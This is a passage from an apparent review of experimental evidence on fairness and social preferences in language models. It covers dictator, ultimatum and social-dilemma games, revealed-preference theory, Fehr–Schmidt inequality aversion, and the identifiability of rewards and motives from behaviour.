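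Chen concludes that Astra is a pure conformist, but the data don't fully support this. Conformity cannot explain the agent's first move, when there is no earlier behaviour to conform to. And when each group favours its own members, the agent's group has also been generous to the agent, so the agent may be reciprocating. One script separated the two explanations by making the candidate from the agent's own group stingy and the outsider generous. Astra favoured the outsider by 7.5 points. Chen interprets this as individual reputation overriding the group's norm, but an agent that only rewarded those who had been kind to it would do the same. The 13 OpenAI models that also favoured strangers with their own group's label are better evidence for conformity, because those strangers had never given anyone anything.

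Unlike the others, Claude Opus 5.5 copied a group that favoured outsiders but hardly copied one that favoured its own members. Its impartiality is not entirely fixed, but something other than imitation seems to limit how far it will favour its own side.

Chen also tested whether conformity predicts behaviour in situations it was not proposed to explain. In one, two members of an agent's own group mistreated it for five rounds. In 14 of 15 models, a public reprimand by the rest of the group did more to restore the agent's stated identification with the group than an apology or repayment did, as expected if agents respond to what the group approves of. Chen also predicted that agents would become more generous to the rest of the group after a member won a prize and shared it, but they did not. The results are less secure for weaker models. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose removed the effect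 of history in GPT-4.1 mini, and Chen makes the full claim only for the nine stronger OpenAI models.

### Using what others believe

Information about other people does not always make models conform. Klingborg, Cimpeanu and Stewart (2026), in *Exploit or conform?*, told three open-weight models what percentage of a community believed it was good to cooperate. The study's games were not allocation tasks, but they tested conformity directly.

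In the Snowdrift game, both players gain $3 if at least one of them cooperates. A lone cooperator pays $1.50, and two cooperators pay $0.75 each. If the other player cooperates, defecting earns $3 and cooperating earns $2.25. If the other player defects, cooperating earns $1.50 and defecting earns nothing. Someone who only wants money should therefore defect when the chance that the other player cooperates is above two thirds.

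Without guidance about what mattered, the models tended to cooperate less as the community's support for cooperation rose. Under the simplest prompt, cooperation collapsed when support reached about two thirds, as if the models were treating the community's beliefs as the probability that the other player would cooperate. The researchers then added "norm utility" to the prompt, so that the user cared about conforming to the community and matching words to actions, as well as money. Cooperation then generally rose with the community's support.

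The same fact about the community led to opposite choices, depending on what the prompt told the model to value. Simply copying the majority can't explain the first result. The second may just show that a model can follow instructions, since the prompt described a user's goals and asked the model to advise that user. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting always pays more, the full prompt also asked for a public statement about which action others should take. As the community's support for cooperation rose, the models increasingly endorsed it but almost never cooperated.

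In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado compared reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, with models that lack explicit reasoning. Across six games of cooperation and punishment, the reasoning models consistently cooperated less. This fits the idea that generosity is a learned first response that further calculation can displace, but another possible explanation is that reasoning draws more attention to the payoffs.

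### Whether learned fairness is still fairness

Children, too, learn norms of fairness from the adults and other children around them, and come to feel guilt or shame when they break those norms. We don't usually conclude that an adult whose parents taught her to share has no concern for anyone else, because how a disposition arose is a separate question from what it now responds to.

A model might learn from text to answer "half" whenever it is asked to split something. It might instead learn to choose whatever leaves the other person reasonably well off, since the text contains people's reasons for sharing as well as the amounts they shared. Both dispositions would give an equal split in a standard dictator game, but only with the second would the split change with the recipient's circumstances.

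In one of Chen's experiments, when agents had no history and could see how wealthy two strangers were, 11 of the 15 OpenAI models gave the poorer stranger between 1.1 and 2.1 points more. A rule of equal division would not produce this difference. The result is weak, because the effect was not statistically reliable across the models as a whole, and the strangers' wealth stopped mattering once the agents had a history. A sceptic can add that helping the poor is also a pattern in text. But if a model has learned to give more to those who have less, its rule takes the recipient into account, and calling that rule a pattern no longer shows that the recipient's payoff is irrelevant.

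Sensitivity to description is not decisive either, because people's generosity also changes when they can take money as well as give it, or when the experimenter labels an option "more fair". Klingborg and colleagues point out that a good adviser should respond to social context, and object only to advice that changes abruptly when the context has barely changed. A person who cares about others might reasonably treat a currency trade differently from a gift, but she has no reason to give more "BTC" than "Bitcoin". The Gemini model's behaviour is therefore much better evidence for the sceptical view than the disguised dictator games are.

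### What people think a model should give

Training a language model on human approval would teach it to divide money equally only if people approve of equal division by a machine. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, measured this approval with Krupka and Weber's method. They asked 1,153 people in the United Kingdom to rate eleven ways of dividing £10. Half rated them as choices by a human dictator, and half as choices by a language model to which a human had delegated the decision.

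The equal split had the highest average rating in both groups. Participants judged eight of the eleven divisions, including the equal split, less appropriate when a model made them. Ratings dropped more for divisions that favoured the dictator than for those that favoured the recipient. When the dictator was a model, nearly twice as many people gave their top rating to handing over the whole £10.

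In a second experiment, 1,505 people in the United States rated responders' decisions in the ultimatum game. They considered it about as appropriate for a model to reject an offer on someone's behalf as for a person to do so, which suggests they don't object to machines enforcing a fairness norm.

The models in these scenarios acted for a human, who would have received any money they kept, so someone had an interest in the money even if the model did not. People still judged the low gifts more harshly. If the people whose approval shapes a model's training feel the same way, the model would learn to avoid small gifts more strongly than a person does. This might be one reason the models in Einwiller and colleagues' experiment usually gave more than half when they did not split equally.

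## How far more choices can narrow the possible motives

A single equal split is compatible with all four explanations, but a researcher can ask the same person or language model to divide money hundreds of times, at many prices and stakes. More choices narrow down the agent's utility function but not always its motive, because different motives can lead to identical divisions at every price.

### What more budgets can pin down

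Afriat's theorem implies that choices satisfying GARP fit some well-behaved utility function. In the form that Fisman and colleagues use, it also implies that if the choices fit any utility function in which the chooser never has enough, then they fit a concave one too. Choices from straight budget lines therefore cannot show that someone's utility function is not concave.

Many functions may still fit a finite set of choices, but in 1982 the economist Hal Varian worked out how much such a set implies about options the chooser has not yet faced. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), empirical work on revealed preference still uses Varian's procedures.

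A dictator divides 12 units one for one between herself and another player, and chooses 6 and 6. We can't infer from this whether she would prefer 5 for herself and 9 for the other player, because that option wasn't available. Someone with utility ln x + ln y would prefer it, since 5 × 9 is more than 6 × 6, while someone with utility min(x, y) would not.

She now gets 8 units, each of which becomes 3 if she passes it on. She can again choose 6 and 6, but now also 5 and 9. If she chooses 6 and 6, she ranks it at least as high as 5 and 9. If she instead chooses 4 and 12, she ranks that at least as high as 6 and 6. In that case, if her utility is concave, 5 and 9 must also be at least as good as 6 and 6, because it is halfway between the other two pairs.

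Varian's method applies this reasoning to every pair of payoffs. It takes one allocation as a reference point and finds the allocations that must be at least as good and those that must be worse. The chooser's indifference curve, which joins all the allocations she likes as much as the reference point, must lie between these two sets. New budgets that cross the old ones narrow the gap between the sets. The method also yields forecasts, because only some points on a new budget are consistent with her earlier choices.

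With 50 budgets per person, Fisman and colleagues obtained quite narrow gaps between the bounds for students who nearly satisfied GARP. For one student, the bounds closely enclosed a straight line with a slope of about −1, so she cared about the total, not who got it. For another, they enclosed nearly a right angle, as they would for someone who cares only about the smaller payoff. A third had a gently curved line, which means that she put more weight on her own payoff. The method breaks down for people whose choices are less consistent, because the "better" and "worse" sets then overlap.

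### Motives that agree at every price

Even perfectly narrow bounds would only give us a ranking of payoffs. Suppose a dictator has T tokens, each worth h points if she keeps it and p points if she passes it on, and the recipient starts with nothing. If she passes t tokens, she gets h(T − t) and the recipient gets pt. An altruist with utility ln x + ln y then maximizes

ln h + ln(T − t) + ln p + ln t.

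The values h and p only add constants, so the best t is always T/2. Someone who follows the rule "pass half the tokens" also passes T/2 on every budget of this kind. The student in Fisman and colleagues' study who gave about half at every price could have been doing either. If she had faced fifty thousand more budgets, we would know her indifference curves almost exactly, but not whether she was working out the best t or following the rule.

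Equal earnings raise a similar problem, but here some of the uncertainty does shrink. If a token is worth h when kept and p when passed, a Fehr–Schmidt agent passes tokens until the payoffs are equal when β is above h/(h + p), and otherwise keeps everything. The table applies this threshold to the token values that Andreoni and Miller used.

| Points if kept, points if passed | Price of giving | Agent equalizes if β is above |
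|---|---|---|
| 1, 4 | 1/4 | 0.20 |
| 1, 3 | 1/3 | 0.25 |
| 1, 2 | 1/2 | 0.33 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2, 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 3, 1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4, 1 | 4 | 0.80 |

An agent that equalizes at a price of 1 but not at a price of 2 has a β between 0.50 and 0.67, and prices in between would narrow the range further. But an agent with any β above 0.8 equalizes on all of these budgets, as does one with utility min(x, y) or one that follows the rule "equalize earnings". The 25 volunteers who always equalized could have been any of the three. Most of them were in earlier sessions, which didn't include the price of 4, so a β above 0.75 was enough for them to always equalize.

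Higher prices would help narrow the range of possible β. An experimenter needs a price of 19 to find out whether someone's β is above 0.95. But choices on these budgets can't identify α at any price, because a Fehr–Schmidt agent never chooses to take less than the other person when an equal division is available.

Other tasks can separate agents that these budgets cannot, such as the ones in which Andreoni and Miller's volunteers chose the value of each point, up to 10 cents. In one of them the chooser had 10 points and the other player had 130. If each point is worth v cents, a Fehr–Schmidt agent's utility is

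10v − α · 120v = v(10 − 120α).

A Fehr–Schmidt agent with α above 1/12 sets the value to zero, so both players get nothing. A strict follower of the equal-earnings rule also chooses zero. An agent with utility min(x, y) cares only about its own 10 points here, so it chooses 10 cents.

Reversing the positions separates the Fehr–Schmidt agent from the rule follower. With 130 points for the chooser and 10 for the other player, the Fehr–Schmidt agent's utility is v(130 − 120β), which rises with v because the model requires β to be below 1. Closing one cent of the gap now costs the agent 13/12 of a cent, compared with 1/12 of a cent when it was behind, and in the model an agent who is ahead will give up less than one cent to do so. The rule follower still chooses zero.

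| Agent | Tokens at prices from 1/4 to 4 | Value per point with 10 against 130 | Value per point with 130 against 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes min(x, y) | Equal earnings | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| Fehr–Schmidt, α = 1, β = 0.9 | Equal earnings | 0 | 10 cents |
| Strictly equalizes earnings | Equal earnings | 0 | 0 |

Nobody in the experiment behaved like the strict rule follower. With 130 points against 10, only one of the 34 volunteers chose less than 10 cents, and she chose 8. With 10 against 130, seven chose less than 10 cents, but only one of them chose zero. The other six fit none of the three rows, since the basic Fehr–Schmidt model also predicts either 0 or 10 here. A dislike of inequality that grows more than proportionally with the gap could explain their choices.

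A defender of the rule can make a similar revision and suppose that the agent wants to obey but gives up when obeying costs too much money. If each cent of inequality lowers the agent's utility by k, its utility is x − k|x − y|, which is the Fehr–Schmidt function with α and β both equal to k. The two hypotheses then predict the same choice in every possible allocation task, not only in those where each cent given up gives the recipient one cent.

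### What utility may depend on

Choices can distinguish the altruist from someone who follows the half-the-tokens rule if the recipient starts with some money. Suppose the rule follower first divides 60 units with a recipient who has nothing, and each unit she gives adds one unit to the recipient's total. She keeps 30 and gives 30, although she could have kept 25 and given 35. In a second choice, she has 44 units, the recipient already has 24, and each unit she gives adds only half a unit to the recipient's total. She gives 22, which leaves her with 22 and the recipient with 35. She could have given 12, which would have left her with 32 and the recipient with 30.

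No utility function that rises with both payoffs fits these choices. In the first task she chose 30 and 30 over an option better than 22 and 35, and in the second she chose 22 and 35 over an option better than 30 and 30. The altruist with utility ln x + ln y also chooses 30 and 30 in the first task, but gives nothing in the second.

This test works only if utility depends on final payoffs alone. If the chooser's utility is ln x + ln g, where g is the number of units she gives away, she gives half in both tasks and the contradiction disappears. This is a version of warm glow. A term for obeying the rule would also remove the contradiction.

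Adding such terms without limit makes the idea of a preference empty. If utility may depend on the act and the situation in any way, we can assign 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. That function fits generous, selfish and random choices equally well. Observing more choices doesn't narrow the possible motives, because we can assign 1 to each new choice too. The function also predicts nothing about situations the agent has not yet faced.

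Andreoni and Miller suggest that preferences over payoffs shift with the setting. If so, GARP would restrict choices within a setting but not across settings. Someone could give half in public and nothing in private, satisfy GARP on the same eleven budgets in each setting, and be counted as having two well-behaved preferences.

The motive a researcher infers from the choices therefore depends on which factors they assume can affect utility, and the choices alone can't show whether those assumptions are right. Researchers can still narrow the possible motives, but they need other evidence to support their assumptions, such as the ratings that Krupka and Weber collected.

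### Rewards that behaviour cannot distinguish

Computer scientists face the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where they try to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. They represent the goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each step the agent might take, and assume the agent tries to collect a large total. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) relate this to revealed preference in economics and note that people can do the same thing for different reasons.

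Some of the ambiguity is harmless. One reward function might give an agent 10 points for finishing a task. Another might give 4 points for getting halfway, subtract them if the agent retreats, and give 6 for finishing. Without discounting, finishing earns 10 points in total under both functions, so the same route is best. Doubling all rewards doesn't change the best route either.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions remain indistinguishable even with infinite data. They treat a source of data as a function f that turns a reward function R into observations. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of data from that source can distinguish R₁ from R₂. This ambiguity is harmless when we want to compute some g(R) from the reward, provided that g(R₁) = g(R₂) whenever f(R₁) =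 f(R₂).

When the recipient starts with nothing, an altruist with utility ln x + ln y and an agent who follows the half-the-tokens rule make the same choices on every linear budget. We can therefore predict choices on more budgets of this kind without knowing which agent we have, but we need to know which one it is to predict what the agent will do when the recipient is already rich.

Observations from a new source may reduce the ambiguity about motives even when another thousand from the same source would not. Skalse and Abate cite earlier work in which combining behaviour from several environments reduced the ambiguity about the reward. In allocation experiments, changing the recipient's starting wealth is one way to change the environment.

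### Separating noise from preference

So far the agents have always chosen their best option, but real people make mistakes. In Fisman and colleagues' experiment, students could click inside the budget line and throw tokens away. Half of them stayed within one token of the line in all 50 tasks, and 84 percent stayed within five. No one with any of the utility functions above has a reason to waste tokens, so most of the choices that wasted them were probably misplaced clicks.

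Andreoni and Miller's data contain a similar check. In one of the tasks about the value of points, both players had 50 points, so there was no inequality to remove. Two of the 34 volunteers still set the value at 5 cents, which cost both players money. Some of the seven who lowered the value when the players had 10 and 130 points may also have had reasons unrelated to inequality.

Cook and colleagues used a noise model in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(U/λ), so better options are more likely but not certain. A Fehr–Schmidt agent with β = 0.6 values an equal split of 10 units at 5 and keeping everything at 4. If these are its only options and λ is 2, it splits equally about 62 percent of the time.

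A second agent might have no noise in this sense but follow a rule of sharing on a random 62 percent of occasions. Repeating the task will never distinguish the two agents, but raising the stake to 100 units will if λ stays the same. The equal split is then better by 10 instead of 1, so the noisy agent chooses it more than 99 percent of the time, while the second agent still chooses it 62 percent of the time.

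Language models make part of this easier, because researchers can repeat a question without the model remembering it, and can sometimes read the scores it assigns to each answer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats those scores as utilities and uses them to estimate attitudes to risk. It finds that being coherent about economic content is clearly different from being indifferent to features that should not matter economically. This is a problem for averaging, because if irrelevant wording always pushes a model towards one option, a thousand repetitions with that wording will give a very precise but biased estimate of its preferences.

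*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences and imperfect decision-making together, and requires the same preference to explain behaviour in different games and to agree with separate measurements. This is a stronger test than a good fit in one game, where different combinations of preference and decision noise can explain the same choices.

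### Goals and mistakes

Systematic mistakes are harder to deal with than random ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. They then ask whether we could work out R if we knew exactly what the agent would do in every situation.

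We could not identify an agent's motives just by observing more of its choices, because any reward fits any behaviour if we choose a suitable planner. An agent that always equalizes payoffs, for example, could have any of several motives.

| What the agent wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Equal payoffs | Picks the best option by its own standard |
| Unequal payoffs | Picks the worst option by its own standard |
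| To do whatever it in fact does | Picks the best option by its own standard |
| Nothing | Equalizes payoffs regardless |

Most people would dismiss all but the top row as silly. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to justify this. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. A program for an agent that wants equality and chooses well needs only two extra minus signs to become one for an agent that wants inequality and chooses badly. The bottom row is also simple by this measure, because its program needs little more than a description of the behaviour.

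They also argue that the sensible explanation of human behaviour is more complicated than the silly ones, because it has to specify human biases in detail. This is the weakest step, and they offer it as a conjecture. Even if the sensible explanation is long, it doesn't follow that a shorter one exists. Human behaviour is itself very complicated, and the shortest program that produces it might well do so through human goals and biases.

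The argument against relying on simplicity may also prove too much. A physicist could replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens, yet a preference for simplicity seems to serve physics well. But this reply doesn't address explanations that reverse both what the agent wants and how it chooses. An agent that wants equality behaves exactly like one that wants inequality and always errs, so no prediction can favour either explanation. The difference matters mainly to someone trying to satisfy the agent's preferences.

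Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share some assumptions that do not come from observing behaviour, because they often agree about what others want and when others have made a mistake. One such assumption, that agents usually choose what they want in simple tasks, is enough to rule out the second row of the table.

Several later studies suggest that imperfect assumptions can be good enough. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) simulated agents with five kinds of bias and tried to learn how they planned. This approach recovered better rewards overall than assuming they were perfectly rational or randomly noisy, although Skalse and Abate report that it had significant practical difficulties. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) identifies conditions under which a small error in the model of the chooser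 causes only a small error in the inferred reward.

Mistakes can even be informative. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of an agent near a hole, with rewards of different sizes in two directions. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so its behaviour does not reveal which one it prefers. An over-optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. But an observer can learn from this only if they know the agent is over-optimistic.

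For equal splits, misunderstanding the rules is a more serious concern than wanting inequality and always failing to get it. Some of Cook and colleagues' language models justified their offers as if they would lose the money after a rejection. A model that wants all the money but misunderstands the rules may make the same offer as one that wants to share. Varying the price of giving might not distinguish the two, because the model could misunderstand the rules at every price. Asking the model what each player would receive after a rejection is a more direct check.

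### Fitting old games and predicting new ones

A hypothesis that can fit any data should predict poorly in new games. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) tested a version of this idea by using GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to simulate human players. They wanted to know which instructions would make it predict people's choices.

Manning and Horton started with six dictator games from Charness and Rabin's experiments, in which a player chooses between two divisions, such as 400 and 600 versus 700 and 300. They gave simulated players scores from 1 to 10 for self-interest, dislike of inequality and concern for the total payoff. They then ran a search for three sets of scores that together reproduced the human choices. For comparison, they ran the same search with traits that should have nothing to do with sharing: fondness for the television show *New Girl*, passion for taxidermy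 and ability to swim.

The table shows the average error, which is the difference between the share of people and the share of simulated players who chose a given option.

| Simulated players | Six dictator games used for fitting | Eight new three-player games |
|---|---|---|
| No added traits | 0.42 | 0.259 |
| Self-interest, inequality, total payoff | 0.20 | 0.206 |
| *New Girl*, taxidermy, swimming | No better than with no added traits | 0.264 |

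The new games used payoffs that, as far as Manning and Horton knew, no experiment with public data had used, and 494 people played them. Players with relevant traits had about a fifth less error than those with no added traits. They also did better in 20 two-stage games from Charness and Rabin, where error fell from 0.52 to 0.17 for the first player and from 0.29 to 0.15 for the second.

The irrelevant traits fit neither the six original games nor the new ones. An economist can give a utility function any shape, but the search could only change scores, so GPT-4o's understanding of the words limited what each trait could explain. The model apparently associates taxidermy only weakly with sharing money.

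In the 11–20 game, each player asks for between 11 and 20 shekels and receives that amount, plus a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the other player. Manning and Horton created agents that always picked a particular number and mixed them in the proportions found among human players. The mixture matched the human data exactly, but when the payoffs changed, it predicted people's choices worse than GPT-4o did without instructions. Agents that reasoned a few steps ahead about the other player fit the original data imperfectly but predicted choices in the new versions much better.

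Testing on new games eliminates explanations that merely restate old choices, but it is less useful against rules general enough to apply across games. Manning and Horton point out that an instruction to offer between $6 and $9 might match people's behaviour in a $20 dictator game but makes no sense in a $5 one. An instruction to give 40 percent of the available money works in both, yet it includes no concern for the recipient.

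## Whether generous offers by language models are strategic, and whether fitted preferences predict other games

An equal offer in the ultimatum game can come from a preference for fairness or from an expectation that a lower offer would be rejected. Researchers have tried to distinguish these explanations in language models by comparing a model's choices across several games. If a fixed ranking of payoffs produces the offers, the same ranking should fit the model's choices in the other games, once we allow for what the model expects the other player to do.

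### Offers with and without a veto

In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) gave both games to ten models released between 2023 and 2025. The stakes were 20, 200, 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 rupees. Half of the prompts stated that the model had no other wealth, and the other half stated that it already had 493 rupees. Each combination of game, stake and wealth got 150 queries, or 3,000 per model. The table shows the average share given across the five stakes.

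| Model | Dictator gift | Ultimatum offer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 35% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 22% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 35% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 2% |

(The paper's list of model identifiers has GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 where its text has GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, so it is uncertain which versions those two rows describe.)

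Only the first five models offered more when the other player could refuse, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did the opposite at the highest stake. Polachek and colleagues call these five strategically sophisticated and suggest that the other five fail to distinguish the two games. But GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5, which are among the other five, treated the games very differently, offering less in the one where a low offer could be refused.

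This is hard to explain by altruism, by strategy or by a mixture of the two. Suppose a dictator's favourite gift is 5 out of 10. In the ultimatum game, an offer of 3 leads to a division she likes less if the responder accepts it, and the responder is no more likely to accept it. More generally, let v(g) be the value she places on the division in which she gives g, v₀ the value of a rejection, and F(g) the chance that the responder accepts. Compared with a certain rejection, an offer of g gains her on average

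F(g) · [v(g) − v₀].

At any g below her favourite gift, the bracket is smaller and F(g) is no larger. So she should never offer less in the ultimatum game than she gives as a dictator, provided she prefers her favourite division to both players getting nothing and thinks larger offers are at least as likely to be accepted as smaller ones. The argument applies to selfish, altruistic and Fehr–Schmidt agents.

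The reversal could reflect a norm that a recipient with no say deserves more protection than a responder who can refuse, but the wording of the prompts suggests a more mundane explanation. Polachek and colleagues adapted it from an experiment that Steffen Andersen and colleagues ran in villages in northeast India, where the instructions deliberately encouraged low offers. Both prompts included the point that the smallest offer would let the proposer leave with the most money, but the ultimatum prompt contained a longer argument for it and added that a responder who wants money should accept anything above zero. A model that follows the advice in its prompt might therefore give less in the ultimatum game.

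Every prompt began by asking the model to respond as if it were human. Repeating this request at the end of the ultimatum prompt raised offers by an estimated 30 percentage points in Kimi K1.5, 21 in Opus 4.1 and 15 in GPT-4, although the payoffs stayed the same.

The five models that offered more under threat of rejection acted as a strategic player would, but a model could also do this by reproducing the known pattern that people offer more in ultimatum games than in dictator games. In the two examples that Polachek and colleagues print, the reasoning DeepSeek-R1 wrote before answering used both the risk of losing everything and the 30 to 50 percent that people typically offer in experiments. Its dictator gifts of almost exactly zero show that it is not unconditionally generous, but they are weak evidence of self-interest because the prompt recommended them. GPT-4's gifts of nearly half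 went against the prompt's advice, so they are better evidence of some default towards sharing, whether that default is a preference or a learned answer.

The effect of stakes is also difficult to reconcile with a preference over payoffs. In the Indian experiment, people's offers fell steadily from 24 percent of 20 rupees to 12 percent of 20,000. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro's ultimatum offers fell steadily like this, and they were tiny throughout. As a dictator, Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half of 200 rupees, a fifth of 2,000 and half of 200,000, in all 300 replies at each stake. A person might give a smaller share of a larger sum, but it is hard to think of a reason to return to half when the sum grows a hundredfold. Random error doesn't explain the pattern either, because the replies at each of these stakes were identical.

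Wealth affected the models' offers more than people's. Telling GPT-4 or Kimi K1.5 that it already had 493 rupees lowered its ultimatum offers by about 15 percentage points, while Andersen and colleagues found no significant effect among their human proposers. These two models are among the least strategic in the table, which counts against the explanation that a proposer with savings might worry less about rejection, because that would best suit a strategic model.

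### Offers above half

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) used only the ultimatum game, but they also asked each model for the lowest share it would accept as a responder. They tested six models at stakes from $10 to $10,000, using short prompts that contained no advice. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the opponent was either a person or another AI.

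| Model | Average offer | Average lowest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

On average, every model offered more than it would have demanded itself. A proposer who doesn't know the responder's threshold has reason to leave some margin, but not to offer more than half. In one reply, Mistral advised a person to keep $1 and offer $9, on the grounds that this made a non-zero outcome most likely. An offer of $9 earns at most $1. An offer of $5 earns more on average if the chance that the responder accepts is above 20 percent, as anyone who knows the game would expect. Offers above half are therefore not a sensible way to make money. They might come from altruism, from a habit of deferring to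 the other side, or from treating any agreement as a success, however little it leaves for the proposer.

Araujo and Uhlig estimate that the larger Llama model offered about 92 percent of $10 when it played for itself against another AI, but about 20 percent when it advised a person in the same position. The lower offer shows that the model could work out a self-interested offer, so its generosity when playing for itself probably doesn't come from misunderstanding the rules. The difference is also evidence against a concern for the responder that applies no matter whose money is offered. However, as with the similar gap in Cook and colleagues' models, the model may just be putting the client first when it advises. The simplest explanation may be that the money is worth nothing to the model itself. Mistral's offers, by contrast, hardly depended on whether it was advising.

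Most of the reasons the models gave concerned the risk of rejection, and even fairness appeared mainly as a way to get the offer accepted. Taken at face value, this supports the strategic explanation, but Araujo and Uhlig warn that such rationales don't reliably show that coherent optimization produced an offer. Some were plainly wrong. Models called the game zero-sum, appealed to tit-for-tat in a one-round game, or described a very generous split as a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Many models also moved away from equal splits when the stake or the opponent changed while still appealing to fairness, so fairness can't fully explain their offers.

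Araujo and Uhlig also calculated how much money the proposers gave up, and concluded that the models do not maximize expected payoffs. They assumed that human responders reject any offer below 25 percent and accept any other, so a proposer who offers 20 percent gets nothing and does worse than one who offers 90 percent. A large loss can therefore mean that a model offered too little, and only the offers themselves show which models were too generous. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training on human feedback made some models too accommodating, but they did not compare models with and without such training.

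### One utility function for several games

These experiments compare offers but don't estimate preferences. Some early work on whether a model's behaviour carries over between games was discouraging. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) tested three chatbots from late 2023 in several trust games. In these games, a sender gives points to a receiver, the points triple on the way, and the receiver can return some of them. Telling a chatbot to be selfish or unselfish affected its behaviour more than the choice of chatbot or game did, and the chatbots' reactions to changed rules looked random.

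In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts approached the question more systematically, with three newer open-weight models: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. They fitted the same utility function to each model's play in three social dilemmas and, separately, to its answers in a series of preference tests. With simpler symbols than theirs, the function is

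U = (1/10) · {m · [(1 − a) · X + a · Y] − q · |X − Y| + e · E}.

X is the model's total payoff, Y is its partner's, and E is an environmental outcome that adds nothing to anyone's earnings. The weight m measures interest in money, and a is the share of that interest that goes to the partner's money. q is positive for inequality aversion and negative for a liking for inequality. The weights m, |q| and e add up to 1.

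An equal split has several possible explanations under this function. In a one-for-one dictator game, an agent with no altruism splits equally if m is 0.6 and q is 0.4. So does an agent whose a is 0.5 and whose q is any positive number. Fitting the function to many different tasks is supposed to distinguish such agents.

Five more parameters describe how a model gets from its preferences to its choices. They measure how reliably it picks the better option, how much it discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one round ahead, how strongly it tends to repeat its last choice, and how often it picks at random. In the dilemmas, where a player has 11 possible actions, the probability of an action is

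P = (1 − ε) · [(1 − ω) · p_full + ω · p_one] + ε/11.

Here ε is the chance of a random choice and ω is the chance of planning only one round ahead. The terms p_full and p_one are the probabilities of the action under full planning and one-round planning. A low contribution might mean that the model gives little weight to its partner's payoff, or that it did not account for a benefit in a later round. Estimating all the parameters together carries that uncertainty into the estimated preferences but, as Abels and colleagues acknowledge, does not guarantee a unique answer.

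In each dilemma, the model played one to five rounds with a scripted partner whose rule it knew, and each player received ten tokens per round. In the public-good game, each contributed token returned less than one token to the contributor but, before any adjustment for unequal returns, more than one to the two players together. In the common-pool game, both players drew on a shared resource that could collapse if they took too much. In the collective-risk game, both could lose some of their remaining tokens if together they contributed less than a threshold.

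The last game illustrates why contributing isn't always generous. Suppose the partner's contribution falls d tokens short of the threshold, and missing it brings a probability r of losing a fraction L of one's remaining tokens. A player who contributes nothing expects to end the round with 10 · (1 − rL), while one who covers the gap keeps 10 − d. Covering it pays whenever

d < 10rL.

If r is 0.9 and L is 1, a selfish player should cover any gap of up to 8 tokens. If r is 0.1 and L is 0.25, she should never contribute, so a contribution suggests some concern for the partner or the environment. Abels and colleagues varied such quantities over 500 scenarios per game, which makes it possible to separate motives that would look the same in a single scenario.

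The preference tests used ten established instruments and five new ones, with 220 menus in total. They included choices between two divisions, from Bruhin and colleagues, and budgets like those of Fisman and colleagues.

Without any instructions about what to value, all three models seemed about equally concerned with their own and the other person's money in the tests, where a was roughly one half, but a was close to zero in all three dilemmas. The environmental weight was also lower in the dilemmas, and q was close to zero in both the tests and the dilemmas. An agent with a equal to exactly one half and q equal to zero cares only about the total, so it has no reason to prefer an equal split of a fixed sum to any other split. The tests therefore don't suggest that these models strongly dislike inequality.

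To check whether the gap arose because the models planned badly over several rounds, Abels and colleagues looked only at final rounds, where there is nothing left to plan for. The preferences fitted to the tests still predicted lower payoffs for the models than they obtained. In the public-good game, these preferences implied a fairly balanced division between the players, but Muse and Qwen kept most of the benefit.

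This is good evidence against a single, fixed concern for others across both settings. It doesn't show which setting reveals what the models really value, if either does. The recipient in the tests was passive, while the partner in the dilemmas also made choices, so a norm of sharing with passive recipients could produce generous test answers and self-interested play in the dilemmas. Reciprocity might also matter, but the utility function has no terms for reciprocity, norms or image.

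### What transfers between games

Abels and colleagues also gave the models 24 personas, such as someone who cares only about her own material outcome or someone who gives her own and others' outcomes equal weight. The instructions imply specific weights for every persona except one, who cares about nothing. These 23 personas therefore test whether the method can recover preferences that the experimenters chose.

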